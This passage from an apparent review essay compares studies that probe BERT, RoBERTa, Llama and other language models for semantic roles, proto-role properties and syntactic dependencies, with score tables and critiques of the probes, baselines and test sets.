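| Label | Layer 0 | Layer 4 | Best score (layer) | Share of the gain reached by layer 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Part of speech | 89.8 | 95.6 | 96.7 (13, 14) | 84% |
| Preposition's function | 54.6 | 78.3 | 90.1 (16) | 67% |
| Preposition's role | 38.4 | 65.4 | 79.2 (15, 17, 18) | 66% |
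| Syntactic dependencies | 83.6 | 91.4 | 96.2 (16) | 62% |
| Semantic dependencies | 81.3 | 87.3 | 93.9 (15) | 48% |

The highest-scoring layer for each task is between 13 and 18, so it barely separates syntax from semantics. How early scores improve separates them better. Scores improve first for parts of speech and last for semantic dependencies, consistent with the pipeline, but they improve about as early for prepositions' roles as for syntactic dependencies.

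Kunz and Kuhlmann (2022), in *Where Does Linguistic Information Emerge in Neural Language Models?*, argue that researchers should ask where information first appears rather than where it is most readable. They measured how much each layer improved on the one before in seven BERT models for seven languages. Two of the tasks were to find a word's grammatical head and the head of that head. By the usual measure, accuracy on these tasks peaked on average at layers 6.1 and 6.7, but the largest improvement from one layer to the next came at about layer 2 for both.

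For parts of speech, the order reversed. Words with an unusual tag, such as nouns used as verbs, peaked later than words with their usual one (layer 6.1 against 3.6), but their largest improvement came earlier (1.3 against 2.3). The patterns also varied between languages.

Kunz and Kuhlmann's results show that the order of two tasks can depend on the measure and the model. They don't show where roles emerge, because the study tested only syntax. Their finding about early layers agrees with part of the earlier study by Tenney, Das and Pavlick. That study found that most of the improvement in the 24-layer BERT came in layers 1 to 7, and suggested that the probe could guess many items from shallow clues.

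### Repeated items in the test sets

A probe can also score well by memorising its training data. Ray Choudhury and Kalra (2023), in *Implications of Annotation Artifacts in Edge Probing Test Datasets*, counted the test items that a probe could label correctly from memory because the same word or pair of phrases had appeared in training. They removed these items and compared the 12-layer BERT with a randomly initialised copy. The table shows the scores for their linear probe. The scores on all items are calculated from the percentage drops they report.

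| Label | Items solvable from memory | BERT, all items | BERT, items left | Random network, items left |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Part of speech | 98% | 96.5 | 81.6 | 17.4 |
| Dependencies | 38% | 76.0 | 69.4 | 32.6 |
| All roles | 32% | 73.3 | 67.8 | 44.5 |
| Proto-roles, first set | 5% | 70.9 | 70.7 | 60.7 |
| Proto-roles, second set | 7% | 76.6 | 75.1 | 69.9 |

Removing the repeated items cuts the gap between parts of speech and roles from about 23 points to 14. When the probe has a hidden layer, removing them cuts the gap from about 13 points to less than 3. So repetition in the test set contributes a good deal to the near-perfect score for parts of speech, but much less to the score for roles.

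Ray Choudhury and Kalra describe the 98% figure as the share of test items whose word had only one tag in training. If that were right, a probe could get 98% from the words alone, but the lexical baselines in the 2019 study reached only about 90. The figure more likely also includes words that appeared in training with both the correct tag and others. Either way, the remaining 2% are unusual words or uses, so the filtered score measures performance on the hardest cases.

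The linear role scores are also low because of how Ray Choudhury and Kalra set up the probe, which has little to do with BERT. They averaged the predicate's vector with the argument's before passing the result to the probe. In the notation used earlier, this forces W₁ and W₂ to be equal, so the probe can't weight the verb and the argument differently. They also used only the top layer, which is rarely the best one.

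The main pattern holds after filtering. Roles and dependency labels remain close, at 67.8 and 69.4 with the linear probe and 80.3 and 80.6 with a hidden layer. On both tasks the trained model still scores much higher than the random one, so the results don't come from the probe alone. The proto-role data had little repetition to remove, and with the linear probe the trained model scores only 10 points higher than the random one on the first set and 5 on the second, so memorisation doesn't explain why proto-role properties are hard to read.

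### Newer and larger models

Waldis, Perlitz and colleagues (2024) made the broadest later comparison in *Holmes: A Benchmark to Assess the Linguistic Competence of Language Models*. They trained linear probes on the last layer of 59 models, using 208 data sets grouped into morphology (the structure of words), syntax, semantics, reasoning and discourse. The models include decoders, which read from left to right, as GPT and most current chatbots do. The largest decoder is Llama-2 with 70 billion parameters. These models are several generations older than those in use in 2026.

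Waldis and colleagues found that the models encode morphology and syntax more strongly than the other three groups. Larger models did better overall. Instruction tuning, which trains a model to follow requests, raised a model's win rate against other models by 10% on average for morphology and 5% for syntax, but lowered it by 3% for semantics.

This supports the general contrast between syntax and semantics but provides little evidence about roles in particular, because semantic roles are only one part of the semantics group, which also includes tasks such as detecting a sentence's tense. The group averages are also hard to compare because the benchmark's F1 score counts rare labels as heavily as common ones. Part-of-speech tagging, which has many labels, therefore scores only about 0.3, while simpler yes-or-no tasks reach 0.6 to 0.9.

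Using only the last layer may also put roles at a disadvantage. In the 24-layer BERT that Liu and colleagues tested, the last layer scored 4.1 points below the best layer for parts of speech and 9.4 points below it for prepositions' roles. They found smaller gaps in the first GPT, of 1.6 and 2.6 points, so the disadvantage may vary between kinds of model.

Decoders did worse than encoders such as BERT, which read the words on both sides of each word. Among models with up to 220 million parameters, encoders won 52% of their comparisons and decoders won 21%. Even the 70-billion-parameter Llama-2 didn't match BERT at labelling the parts of speech of the 20 most common words. Waldis and colleagues suspect this is because a decoder's hidden state contains nothing about later words.

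That limitation should affect some role probes more than others. In "I was booked for 2 nights", a decoder computes the hidden state of *for* before it reaches *2 nights*, so the state can't reliably show that the phrase gives a duration. Liu and colleagues' linear probe, which saw only the preposition, scored 66.2% on roles with GPT and 79.6% with the 12-layer BERT. Tenney and colleagues' probe saw both the verb and the argument, and the hidden state of whichever comes second can carry information about the first. With that probe, GPT scored 92.0 on core roles and the BERT of the same size scored 93.6.

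Word order may not be the whole explanation, because the two models also had different training data, and the two tasks and probes differ. But a fair test of roles in a decoder should include a hidden state taken after the model has read both the predicate and the whole argument.

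## One corpus labelled with three sets of roles

The role labels, proto-role properties and dependency labels in the edge probing study came from different texts, so their scores could differ because of the text or the amount of data as well as the labels. In 2020 Kuznetsov and Gurevych compared role schemes by probing for PropBank, VerbNet and FrameNet roles on the same arguments in the same sentences. They used multilingual BERT, an older 12-layer model trained on text in many languages.

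### The data and the scores

The English data started as newspaper text with PropBank labels. To add the other two schemes, Kuznetsov and Gurevych used SemLink, a resource that lists which PropBank roles correspond to which VerbNet and FrameNet roles. They kept an occurrence of a verb only if each of its roles had an unambiguous counterpart in both schemes (Kuznetsov 2021, *The Role of Linguistics in Probing Task Design*). This left 23,900 arguments in 11,300 sentences. The German corpus, which already had all three kinds of label, supplied 5,500 arguments in 2,800 sentences.

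All of these are core roles of verbs, so the selection leaves out modifiers, which were the harder kind of role in the edge probing study. It probably also leaves out some difficult verbs.

The probe is the additive one described earlier, and it isn't given a label for the verb's sense. The table gives its accuracy on the trained model and on a copy with random weights.

| Label | Role labels, English | English (%) | Untrained (%) | Role labels, German | German (%) | Untrained (%) |
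|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Part of speech | – | 97 | 40 | – | 97 | 26 |
| Dependencies | – | 95 | 42 | – | 95 | 41 |
| PropBank | 5 | 96 | 67 | 10 | 71 | 49 |
| VerbNet | 23 | 94 | 47 | 29 | 73 | 30 |
| FrameNet | 189 | 92 | 18 | 300 | 59 | 10 |

In English, the direct probe scores within five points of its part-of-speech result on every role scheme. PropBank roles score a point higher than dependencies, so Kuznetsov and Gurevych's statement that core roles lag behind grammatical labels is true only of VerbNet and FrameNet. A linear probe can therefore read core roles about as well as syntax when it has enough examples and is given the arguments.

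The choice of scheme still matters. On identical arguments, the probe's error rate is 8% with FrameNet labels and 4% with PropBank labels. All the scores are probably slightly too high, because each comes from the best of 20 passes through the training data, and that pass was chosen using the same sentences that produced the score.

### Label count and training data

The German role scores are 21 to 33 points lower than the English ones, although the two syntactic scores are the same in both languages. Kuznetsov and Gurevych attribute the gap to the smaller German corpus. Examples are scarcest in schemes with many labels. English has on average about 4,800 arguments per PropBank label, 1,000 per VerbNet label and 126 per FrameNet label, while German has only 18 per FrameNet label.

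Kuznetsov trained the English probes on samples of 100 to 5,000 sentences. The probes for parts of speech, dependencies and PropBank roles stopped improving after 1,000 to 2,000 sentences, while the VerbNet and FrameNet probes kept improving. A study with a small corpus would therefore make VerbNet and FrameNet roles look harder to read than they are.

But data size doesn't explain the German PropBank score. The English PropBank probe levelled off with fewer sentences than the German corpus contains, yet the German probe reached only 71%. The number of examples per label doesn't explain it either, since German PropBank has about 550, while English FrameNet has 126 and scores 92%.

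Part of the answer is that the two sets of "PropBank" labels differ. The German labels began as FrameNet annotations, which other researchers later converted to numbered roles, apparently one frame at a time. In Kuznetsov's examples, the German verbs for *welcome*, *criticise* and *regret* belong to one frame, and their objects are Arg3. The verb for *defend* belongs to another frame, and its object is Arg1. A German probe therefore needs information about the kind of verb to label an object, while an English probe can rely much more on grammatical position.

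This doesn't explain why VerbNet accuracy drops from 94% to 73%. The smaller corpus probably accounts for much of that drop, but the language and the source of the text changed too, and no experiment separated these causes.

Syntactic scores also depend on the scheme. In *Do Neural Language Models Show Preferences for Syntactic Formalisms?*, Kulmizev, Ravishankar and colleagues probed BERT and ELMo models in 13 languages for two styles of dependency tree. According to Kuznetsov, both kinds of model fitted Universal Dependencies better than the other style. The size of any gap between syntax and roles therefore depends on which scheme is used for each.

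### The missing lexical baseline

Even with the untrained model, the probe can memorise words and positions. This is enough to score 67% on English PropBank, partly because two labels dominate. In a larger set of core arguments that Kuznetsov took from the same source, 86% are Arg0 or Arg1. The probe's error is 88% lower with the trained model than with the untrained model for PropBank, 89% lower for VerbNet and 90% lower for FrameNet. By that measure, the three schemes are almost equally readable in English, although they differ greatly in their number of labels.

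However, the untrained model lacks both trained word vectors and trained processing of context. A lexical baseline would remove only the trained processing of context, but the study doesn't have one, so it can't show how much of the 92–96% comes from context. In "The girl ate fruit", a probe could label both arguments correctly from the words alone, because only the girl can eat. The lexical baseline from the edge probing study can't be used instead, because it comes from different data and a stronger probe.

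*Probing for Predicate Argument Structures in Pretrained Language Models* (Conia and Navigli, 2022) did include a lexical baseline, though for a different task. The probe was given only the verb's vector and predicted which PropBank roles appeared with that verb in the sentence. With an English BERT, a linear probe had an F1 of 72.8 on the untrained model, 75.1 on context-free vectors and 85.7 on a weighted average of the trained layers.

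The trained word vectors improved on the random ones by only about two points. For PropBank, the verb's context-free vector seems to help mainly by identifying the verb, which a random vector can also do. The result doesn't cover the argument's own words. Trained word vectors might help more with VerbNet and FrameNet, which group verbs with similar behaviour or meaning.

Conia and Navigli's results also suggest that the findings may not extend beyond verbs. Nouns such as *producer* can have arguments too. When the researchers trained the probe on verbs and tested it on nouns, it scored 63.3, lower than the 68.5 scored by a probe trained on nouns with a random model.

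### Which layers the probe reads

Kuznetsov and Gurevych were more interested in which layers the probe drew on than in its scores. As in the edge probing work, the probe learns a weighted average of the layers, and more useful layers tend to get larger weights. Here the predicate and the argument each have their own set of weights.

The next table gives the centre of gravity of the weights, which is higher when the probe relies more on later layers. For dependencies, the head is in the predicate column and the word attached to it is in the argument column.

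| Label | English, predicate | English, argument | German, predicate | German, argument |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dependencies | 5.36 | 5.57 | 6.01 | 5.99 |
| PropBank | 5.47 | 6.11 | 5.18 | 6.12 |
| VerbNet | 4.28 | 6.05 | 5.24 | 6.06 |
| FrameNet | 4.36 | 6.16 | 5.13 | 5.75 |

A probe that only had to name the word itself had a centre of 4.80 in English and 5.20 in German.

A centre near 6 is hard to interpret alone, because equal weights on all the layers would give about the same number. Kuznetsov and Gurevych therefore also compared the whole pattern of weights, using the Kullback–Leibler divergence:

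D(P‖Q) = Σ P(ℓ) log(P(ℓ)/Q(ℓ))

Here P and Q are the layer weights for two tasks, and D is zero when they are identical. In both languages and all three schemes, the weights for arguments resembled those for dependencies and parts of speech. The weights for VerbNet and FrameNet predicates resembled those for identifying a word or its dictionary form. The weights for PropBank predicates resembled the syntactic ones in English but the word-identity ones in German, as expected, since the German labels were derived from frames.

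This division of labour suits FrameNet roles because each one combines the kind of event with a participant's place in it. Suppose the probe has to choose between the roles Buyer and Goods, which go with *bought*, and Communicator and Evaluee, which go with *criticised*. It can give each label these points:

| Information | Buyer | Goods | Communicator | Evaluee |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The verb is *bought* | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
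| The verb is *criticised* | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| The argument is the subject | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| The argument is the object | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |

For the subject of *bought*, Buyer scores 2 points and every other label scores at most 1. The other three cases work the same way. The verb narrows the choice to one frame and the position determines the role within it, so adding their points is enough to identify the role. This helps explain how a linear probe can handle 189 labels.

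VerbNet uses the same role names for many verbs, so reversals like the one between *fear* and *frighten* affect it more. An accuracy of 94% could mean that such reversals are rare in this corpus, or that the model's vectors already combine verb and position. Kuznetsov and Gurevych don't give scores for separate groups of verbs, so their results can't distinguish these explanations.

They conclude that the lower layers of multilingual BERT encode the sense of the predicate. The evidence supports the weaker claim that the probe uses layers from which the verb itself is easy to identify. Identifying the verb is often enough to predict its sense, because many verbs nearly always occur in one sense. Conia and Navigli found that a linear probe picked the right PropBank sense 84.8% of the time even on a random model, compared with 94.4% using the trained layers. For identifying senses, their probe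 weighted BERT's layers fairly evenly, with slightly more weight on the top ones.

Their probe for the set of roles around a verb relied mostly on layers 6 to 10, and with multilingual BERT it made almost no use of the first five. The two results may be compatible, because predicting which roles occur in a particular sentence requires information about the other words, whereas Kuznetsov and Gurevych's probe received the argument separately and could use the predicate's vector just to identify the verb.

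### Proto-role properties one at a time

Kuznetsov and Gurevych also replaced role labels with eleven proto-role properties. About 9,700 arguments were rated on these properties from 1 to 5, and a separate linear regression predicts the ratings for each property. Each regression's score is R², the share of the variation in the ratings that it predicts. A score of 1 is perfect, and 0 is no better than always guessing the average rating.

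| Property | Type | R² | Untrained |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sentient | agent | 0.83 | 0.07 |
| Aware of the event | agent | 0.78 | 0.09 |
| Acts with volition | agent | 0.75 | 0.11 |
| Instigates the event | agent | 0.68 | 0.21 |
| Exists as a physical thing | agent | 0.63 | 0.03 |
| Changes location | agent | 0.49 | 0.04 |
| Stationary | patient | 0.39 | 0.05 |
| Changes state | patient | 0.37 | 0.01 |
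| Changes possession | patient | 0.26 | −0.01 |
| Created | patient | 0.22 | 0.01 |
| Destroyed | patient | 0.11 | 0.00 |

Every agent property scores higher than every patient property, but part of this pattern comes from the choice of measure. An earlier version of Kuznetsov and Gurevych's paper reported the average squared error and found no clear difference between agent and patient properties. The error for "destroyed" was 0.61, smaller than the 0.87 for volition, even though "destroyed" has by far the lower R². Few events destroy anything, so most arguments probably had similar ratings for "destroyed". Guessing the usual rating would then produce small errors, and the probe would have little variation to predict.

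The lack of a lexical baseline matters even more here. Whether a participant is sentient depends mainly on what it is, so a context-free vector for *girl* may be enough to predict a high rating. The top score of 0.83 is therefore weak evidence that BERT represents the participant's role in the event. Volition and instigation depend more on the verb, though people are more likely than objects to act deliberately.

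The edge probing study predicted all the properties with one probe and found nearly equal layer weights. With separate probes, the predicate's weights still showed no clear layer preference, but for some properties the argument's weights followed the same pattern as for dependencies and role labels. These were mostly agent properties, and mostly ones whose high ratings go with subject position. One exception was "stationary", which counts as a patient property but behaves like the agent ones in these data. Kuznetsov and Gurevych note that the match between subject preference and layer pattern is only approximate.

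One explanation is that the probe predicts volition partly by detecting subjects. If so, grammar contributes to scores for proto-role properties, as it does for PropBank roles, and less of the probe's success reflects a separate representation of agency.

Small data sets may also hide a pattern in the layers. When Kuznetsov reduced the English training data for the role and syntax probes, the probes' layer weights became more uniform. Uniform weights can mean that information is spread through the model, or that the probe had too few examples to learn which layers were useful.

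### Frames and roles in later models

Several studies from 2025 and 2026 use the same role schemes with larger models, but they mostly test the models' answers. In *Do LLMs Encode Frame Semantics?*, Chundru, Poddar and colleagues (2025) asked Llama-3.1-8B, an open model with 8 billion parameters, to choose the FrameNet frame for a word in a sentence. It was right 83.5% of the time with a few examples in the prompt, and 91.9% of the time after training on FrameNet data. *FrameBench* (Yano and Sasano, September 2026) tested models in English and Japanese on which frame a verb evokes in different contexts. It reported that several large models scored above the human reference, while small models had difficulty.

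Assigning FrameNet roles requires finding a verb's arguments as well as choosing its frame. *Can LLMs Extract Frame-Semantic Arguments?* (2025) tested how well models of 0.5 to 72 billion parameters find the arguments. Larger models generally did better, though fine-tuned small ones could compete, and performance still dropped on unfamiliar kinds of text.

Spaulding, Ahmed and Martin (2025), in *On the Role of Semantic Proto-roles in Semantic Analysis*, asked GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, for both PropBank roles and proto-role properties. Given a verb, its arguments and its role definitions, GPT-4o labelled 93.6% of 44,609 core arguments correctly. Its role labels also agreed with its property judgements. It labelled as Arg0 90.5% of the arguments it judged to instigate an event and 77.5% of those it judged to act with volition. The link between patient properties and Arg1 was weaker.

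These accuracies can't be compared directly with the probe's. The prompt gave GPT-4o definitions such as "eater" and "meal", whereas the probe had to learn what each label meant from examples. A correct answer also doesn't show whether the model had computed the role before it was asked.

*FrameEOL* (2025) uses hidden states from models that read left to right. It puts the sentence into a prompt that ends with a question about which FrameNet frame the verb evokes, then takes the final layer's vector for the last word of the prompt. By that point the model has read the whole sentence, so the method avoids the disadvantage these models have when a probe reads a word early in the sentence. But the vector may contain information the model computed in response to the question. A similar method for roles would measure what a model can compute when prompted for them, while Kuznetsov and Gurevych's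 probe measured what multilingual BERT computed without such a prompt.

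## Linear probes compared with stronger readers

A linear probe may score low on semantic roles because the information is missing or because it is hard to read. To find out which, researchers can give the task to a stronger reader, such as a probe with a hidden layer, a full parser, or the whole model after further training. Two studies, from 2020 and 2022, did this with BERT and similar models. The stronger reader usually scored higher, but neither study fully explains why.

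### Syntactic and semantic graphs from the same models

*Infusing Finetuning with Semantic Dependencies* (Wu, Peng and Smith, 2020) tested BERT and RoBERTa, a 2019 model with the same basic design. The probe had to recover all the links between words in a sentence, instead of labelling one argument at a time. It was tested on both syntactic dependency trees and semantic graphs for text from the *Wall Street Journal*. The semantic graphs were in a format called DM, which links predicates directly to their arguments and has 59 labels.

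The sentence "A similar technique is almost impossible to apply to other crops" shows the difference:

| Pair of words | Syntactic tree | Semantic graph |
|---|---|---|
| *technique* and *apply* | no direct link: *technique* is the subject of *impossible* | *technique* is an argument of *apply* |
| *crops* and *apply* | linked only through the preposition *to* | *crops* is an argument of *apply* |

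The semantic graph leaves out words with little meaning of their own, such as the *to* in "to apply". A word can also be an argument of several predicates, so the graph can link *John* to both verbs in "Mary persuaded John to leave". DM labels record the same kind of information about who or what takes part in an event as PropBank roles do, though the two label sets are different.

Wu and colleagues compared a linear probe with a full parser on each kind of graph. The probe used frozen vectors and had no hidden layers. The full parser added hidden layers and fine-tuned the language model, which means training the model's own weights further on the parsing task. In the table, the syntactic score is the percentage of words with the right head and label, and the semantic score is F1 over labelled links.

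| Model | Graph | Fine-tuned parser | Probe | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RoBERTa, base size | syntactic | 95.2 | 81.7 | 13.5 |
| RoBERTa, base size | semantic | 94.2 | 70.7 | 23.5 |
| RoBERTa, large size | syntactic | 95.3 | 77.7 | 17.6 |
| RoBERTa, large size | semantic | 94.4 | 67.7 | 26.7 |
| BERT, base size | syntactic | 94.6 | 81.0 | 13.6 |
| BERT, base size | semantic | 93.6 | 70.4 | 23.2 |

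The fine-tuned parser does about equally well on both graphs, but the probe trails it by about 10 points more on the semantic graph than on the syntactic one. With the smaller RoBERTa, the parser got every link and label right in about half the sentences for both graphs, while the probe did so in 13.9% of sentences for syntax and 3.1% for semantics. Wu and colleagues conclude that syntax is easier to extract from these models than predicate-argument structure.

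The larger semantic gap appears in all three models, and early tests with other semantic formats gave similar results. But the study has no untrained model, lexical baseline or control task, so it can't show how much of either probe score comes from the language model's training, or whether that training helped less with semantics than with syntax.

The parser also differs from the probe in two ways at once, because it has hidden layers and its training changes the language model itself. A parser with hidden layers on frozen vectors would separate the two effects, but the study doesn't include one.

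The additive limit described earlier probably doesn't explain the gap. Wu and colleagues built both systems on a parser by Dozat and Manning that scores a pair of words by multiplying their vectors. If the probe kept that step, it is a product probe, although the paper calls it linear.

Two details of the method may instead have contributed to the gap between syntax and semantics. In a syntactic tree, each word has exactly one head, and Wu and colleagues used an algorithm that finds the best complete tree, which can correct some of a weak probe's mistakes. For semantic graphs, the probe predicted separately whether each pair of words was linked. Liu and colleagues gave their probe the linked pairs, so it only had to label them, and it scored 93.9% on semantic dependencies. The models and test conditions differ, but finding the links may be much of the difficulty.

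The other detail is the learning rate, which controls how far each training step changes the weights. Wu and colleagues used the same low rate for the probe as for fine-tuning, without tuning it, so the probe may not have finished learning. This could also help explain why the larger RoBERTa scored lower than the smaller one. They interpret that result as a sign that larger models don't necessarily make structure easier to read.

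### Adding semantic graphs during fine-tuning

If RoBERTa has trouble with predicate-argument structure, supplying that structure might help it with other tasks. Wu and colleagues tested this on the GLUE language-understanding tests. A separate parser produced a semantic graph for each sentence. A small network on top of RoBERTa then passed information between linked words, using different weights for different link labels, and the researchers trained the whole system on each test.

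| Addition to the smaller RoBERTa | Average GLUE score |
|---|---|
| None | 86.4 |
| Syntactic links with labels | 86.7 |
| Semantic links without labels | 86.8 |
| Semantic links with labels | 87.0 |

Semantic graphs raised the average by 0.6 points, twice the improvement from syntactic graphs. The larger RoBERTa also gained 0.6 points. But most of the improvement came from semantic links without labels, and the labels added only about 0.2 points. The researchers measured these scores on development data that they also used to choose settings, so differences this small are uncertain.

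The graphs helped more when training data was limited. In judging whether one sentence follows from another, they raised accuracy from 58.7% to 61.2% with 392 training examples, but only from 87.7% to 87.9% with 392,000. RoBERTa could apparently learn most of what the graphs provided from enough examples.

One diagnostic test depends directly on who did what. For example, "The judge by the actor stopped the banker" does not imply "The banker stopped the actor", though every word in the second sentence appears in the first. On items like this, where the second sentence doesn't follow, RoBERTa was right 68.1% of the time without the graphs and 71.0% with them. The graphs slightly lowered scores on questions about word meaning and general knowledge.

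These results suggest that RoBERTa didn't always use predicate-argument structure when a task required it. They don't show that its vectors lacked the information, since a model can fail to use information its vectors contain.

### A predicate's sense and its set of roles

Conia and Navigli's 2022 study is a cleaner comparison, because it keeps the language model frozen and changes only the probe. As described earlier, the probe receives the predicate's vector and predicts either its PropBank sense or the set of roles that appear with it in the sentence. The researchers trained a linear version and one with a hidden layer. These are the scores for verbs with BERT, in accuracy for senses and F1 for role sets:

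| Target | Vector | Linear | Hidden layer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sense | untrained model | 84.8 | 84.3 |
| Sense | context-free | 84.7 | 86.4 |
| Sense | average of trained layers | 94.4 | 94.2 |
| Role set | untrained model | 72.8 | 75.9 |
| Role set | context-free | 75.1 | 76.3 |
| Role set | average of trained layers | 85.7 | 89.4 |

On the trained model, the hidden layer makes almost no difference for senses but adds 3.7 points for role sets. On RoBERTa, it adds 3.2 points for role sets. The additive limit for pairs of vectors can't explain these gains, because the probe reads only one vector.

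Conia and Navigli attribute this gain to the probe's greater ability to learn the task, because the hidden layer also adds 3.1 points on the untrained model. They therefore argue that the gain doesn't show that BERT stores role sets non-linearly.

That conclusion depends on comparing the gains in points. On the trained model, the linear probe falls 14.3 points short of a perfect score, and the hidden layer closes 26% of that gap. On the untrained model, the hidden layer closes only 11% of a 27.2-point gap. By this measure, the hidden layer helps more when BERT is trained, so some of the gain may come from information that BERT encodes non-linearly. The study has no control task with random labels, which might help to decide between the two measures.

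Probes for verb senses relied on different layers of BERT than probes for verb role sets did. The difference was smaller in RoBERTa. For nouns such as *producer*, the two kinds of probe weighted the layers similarly. When Conia and Navigli trained multilingual probes separately on English and Chinese verbs, the probes relied on roughly the same layers in both languages.

Probes transferred poorly from nouns to verbs as well as from verbs to nouns:

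| BERT probe trained on | Tested on verbs | Tested on nouns |
|---|---|---|
| Verbs | 85.7 | 63.3 |
| Nouns | 67.5 | 77.5 |
| Same kind of word, untrained model | 72.0 | 68.5 |

In both directions, the transferred probe scored below a probe trained on an untrained model. Conia and Navigli take this as evidence that BERT represents the roles of verbs and nouns differently. But the baseline had an advantage, because it was trained and tested on the same kind of word. It could learn which roles are common with nouns, for example, while a probe trained on verbs could not. Nouns also have patterns that verbs lack. The noun *writer* is both the predicate and the word for the person who writes. A fairer baseline would be a probe trained on verbs with the untrained model and then tested on nouns.

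Conia and Navigli also trained a much stronger reader, a large recurrent network on top of frozen BERT, to do complete role labelling. With the smaller BERT, it scored 91.8 F1 on verbs in a benchmark that identifies each argument by its main word and includes senses in the score. Using separate layer averages for predicates and arguments, and training on role sets, raised this to 92.2. With the larger BERT, the same changes raised the score from 91.7 to 92.8. Accurate role labelling therefore does not require fine-tuning BERT, although the recurrent network may have learned much of the task itself.

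### Three explanations for a gap

A stronger reader can beat a linear probe for at least three reasons, and more than one may apply at once.

The model may use a non-linear code, such as separate entries for the verb and the argument's position in the *fear* and *frighten* example.

The information may instead be spread over several tokens. In "Mary was given a book by John", the vectors for *was*, *given* and *by* could each hold part of the information that John is the giver. A linear probe that reads only one token would miss the rest, even if the encoding were simple.

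Or the stronger probe may learn the task itself from the words and their order.

Different changes to the experiment test these explanations:

| Explanation | Change to make | Result that supports it |
|---|---|---|
| Non-linear code | Add a hidden layer on both the trained and the untrained model | The trained model gains much more |
| Information spread over tokens | Keep the probe linear but let it read more tokens | The score rises by more than it does with context-free vectors of the same tokens |
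| Probe learns the task | Use random labels or an untrained model, or test on unseen verbs | The stronger probe also improves on the random labels or untrained model, or loses its advantage on unseen verbs |

Even these controls can't always distinguish the first explanation from the third. Training may make the verb and the position easy to read without combining them. A probe's hidden layer would then gain more on the trained model, but the probe would be combining them itself. Testing on unseen verbs helps, because a probe that has only learned a list of verb patterns should fail on them. Finding out whether the model combines the verb and the position would also require intervening on the model.

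### Single tokens and pooled tokens

A study of drug names by Khwaja, Chen and colleagues (2026), *Tracing Pharmacological Knowledge in Large Language Models*, illustrates the second explanation but also shows how easily such a result can mislead. The researchers trained linear probes to distinguish two classes of drug with opposite effects, such as central nervous system stimulants and depressants. They used two models with 8 billion parameters, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and a biomedical model based on Llama.

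The name of each drug class takes up several tokens. Khwaja and colleagues trained some probes on the vectors of individual tokens and others on the sum of all the vectors in the name. Before the first layer, the single-token probes were 52% to 64% accurate, where guessing would give 50%, and the summed-vector probes were 100% accurate. The summed-vector probes also did much better in later layers. Khwaja and colleagues conclude that the meaning of a drug class is spread across its tokens.

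The result before the first layer has a simpler explanation. There, a token's vector depends only on which token it is. The names "central nervous system stimulants" and "central nervous system depressants" share their first three words, so the probe can't tell the class from the vectors for those words. The sum includes the words that differ, and it should be the same in every prompt that contains the same name, so the probe only has to separate two fixed vectors. It can do that without any knowledge of drugs.

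Khwaja and colleagues also copied hidden states between prompts to see which ones changed the model's answer. In early layers, tokens in the middle of the class name had more effect than the last token. But in one of their examples, the two class names, "vasoconstrictor agents" and "bronchoconstrictor agents", end in the same word. Copying the vector for *agents* in an early layer would therefore change little, regardless of where the model stores the meaning.

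A similar experiment on roles could avoid this problem by using the same words in both classes. If the word vectors before the first layer don't encode position, "Mary pushed John" and "John pushed Mary" have the same sum. A probe on that sum would perform at chance, so any success at later layers would have to come from the model's processing of word order.

### Role labelling by fine-tuned and prompted models

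Unlike most role probes, full role labelling requires a system to find each argument and its exact boundaries. The next table gives F1 scores on CoNLL-2012, a benchmark of OntoNotes text labelled with PropBank roles, including modifiers.

| System | Trained on role labels? | F1 |
|---|---|---|
| BERT, base size | yes | 86.2 |
| DeBERTa, a later encoder | yes | 87.5 |
| RoBERTa with added syntactic information | yes | 88.6 |
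| Llama-3-8B | yes | 88.1 |
| Llama-3-8B, prompted | no | 18.9 |
| ChatGPT, prompted with similar examples | no | 82.8 |
| gpt-oss-120b, prompted without examples | no | 42.2 |
| gpt-oss-120b, prompted with a dependency parse | no | 44.3 |

*Revisiting Semantic Role Labeling* (Youm, Jones and Dorr, 2026) reports the results for BERT, DeBERTa and gpt-oss-120b, an open model from OpenAI. The other results come from *LLMs Can Also Do Well!* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2025), which tested Llama and took the ChatGPT and RoBERTa scores from earlier work. The score of 42.2 is slightly doubtful because the precision and recall published with it imply about 40.3.

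Fine-tuning raised Llama's score from 18.9 to 88.1, even though both versions received the predicate, descriptions of its roles and a chance to correct their own answers. The fine-tuned Llama scores only about two points higher than BERT, despite being many times larger. *Emergent Semantic Role Understanding in Language Models* (2026) compares frozen and fine-tuned versions of much smaller models.

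Llama's low score when prompted is weak evidence that it lacked information about roles. It had to reproduce the sentence with tags around each argument, and a missing word or misplaced tag could make an answer wrong. Its high score after fine-tuning also does not prove that it had the information beforehand. Llama could have learned much of the task from the about 75,000 sentences in the training set, just as a strong probe can.

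A model can choose the right semantic role and still be marked wrong if it gets the phrase boundaries wrong. In an example from Youm and colleagues, gpt-oss-120b labelled only the word *fruit* as Arg0, but the benchmark required the whole subject, a long phrase about fruit whose red skin shows a hint of black. The model marked the full phrase when the prompt included a dependency parse. The researchers found that the parse mainly improved boundaries and had little effect on the choice of role.

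GPT-4o was also better at labelling arguments than at finding them. Its accuracy on core roles was about 94% when prompts supplied all of a verb's arguments together, and 88% when it was asked about one argument at a time. When it had to find everything itself, Spaulding and colleagues report that it got fewer than 25% completely right. An answer counted only if the predicate, sense, argument boundaries and role were all correct, and many of the errors came from the steps before role labelling.

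FrameNet results follow a similar pattern. In *Can LLMs Extract Frame-Semantic Arguments?*, models received the frame and had to find and label its arguments. GPT-4o scored 59.2 F1 with examples in the prompt, while a fine-tuned Qwen model with 72 billion parameters scored 79.4. Scores also depended heavily on the answer format. The smaller GPT-4o-mini scored 34.2 when it had to insert tags into the sentence and 47.1 when it could list the arguments separately. *The Multilingual FrameNet Corpus* (Fiumanò, Lazzari and colleagues, 2026) reviews earlier work and also concludes that language models need fine-tuning to approach specialised systems for frames and their roles.

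All the prompted models in these studies are much weaker than the strongest models of late 2026, so their scores are poor evidence of what current models can do from a prompt.

Fine-tuned models also have difficulty with roles that were absent from their training data. Phi-4, a model with 14 billion parameters, scored 78.5 on the full FrameNet test after fine-tuning. It scored 70.8 on unseen frames and 51.5 on unseen roles, even though the prompt defined each role.

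## Verbs whose subject can be agent or patient

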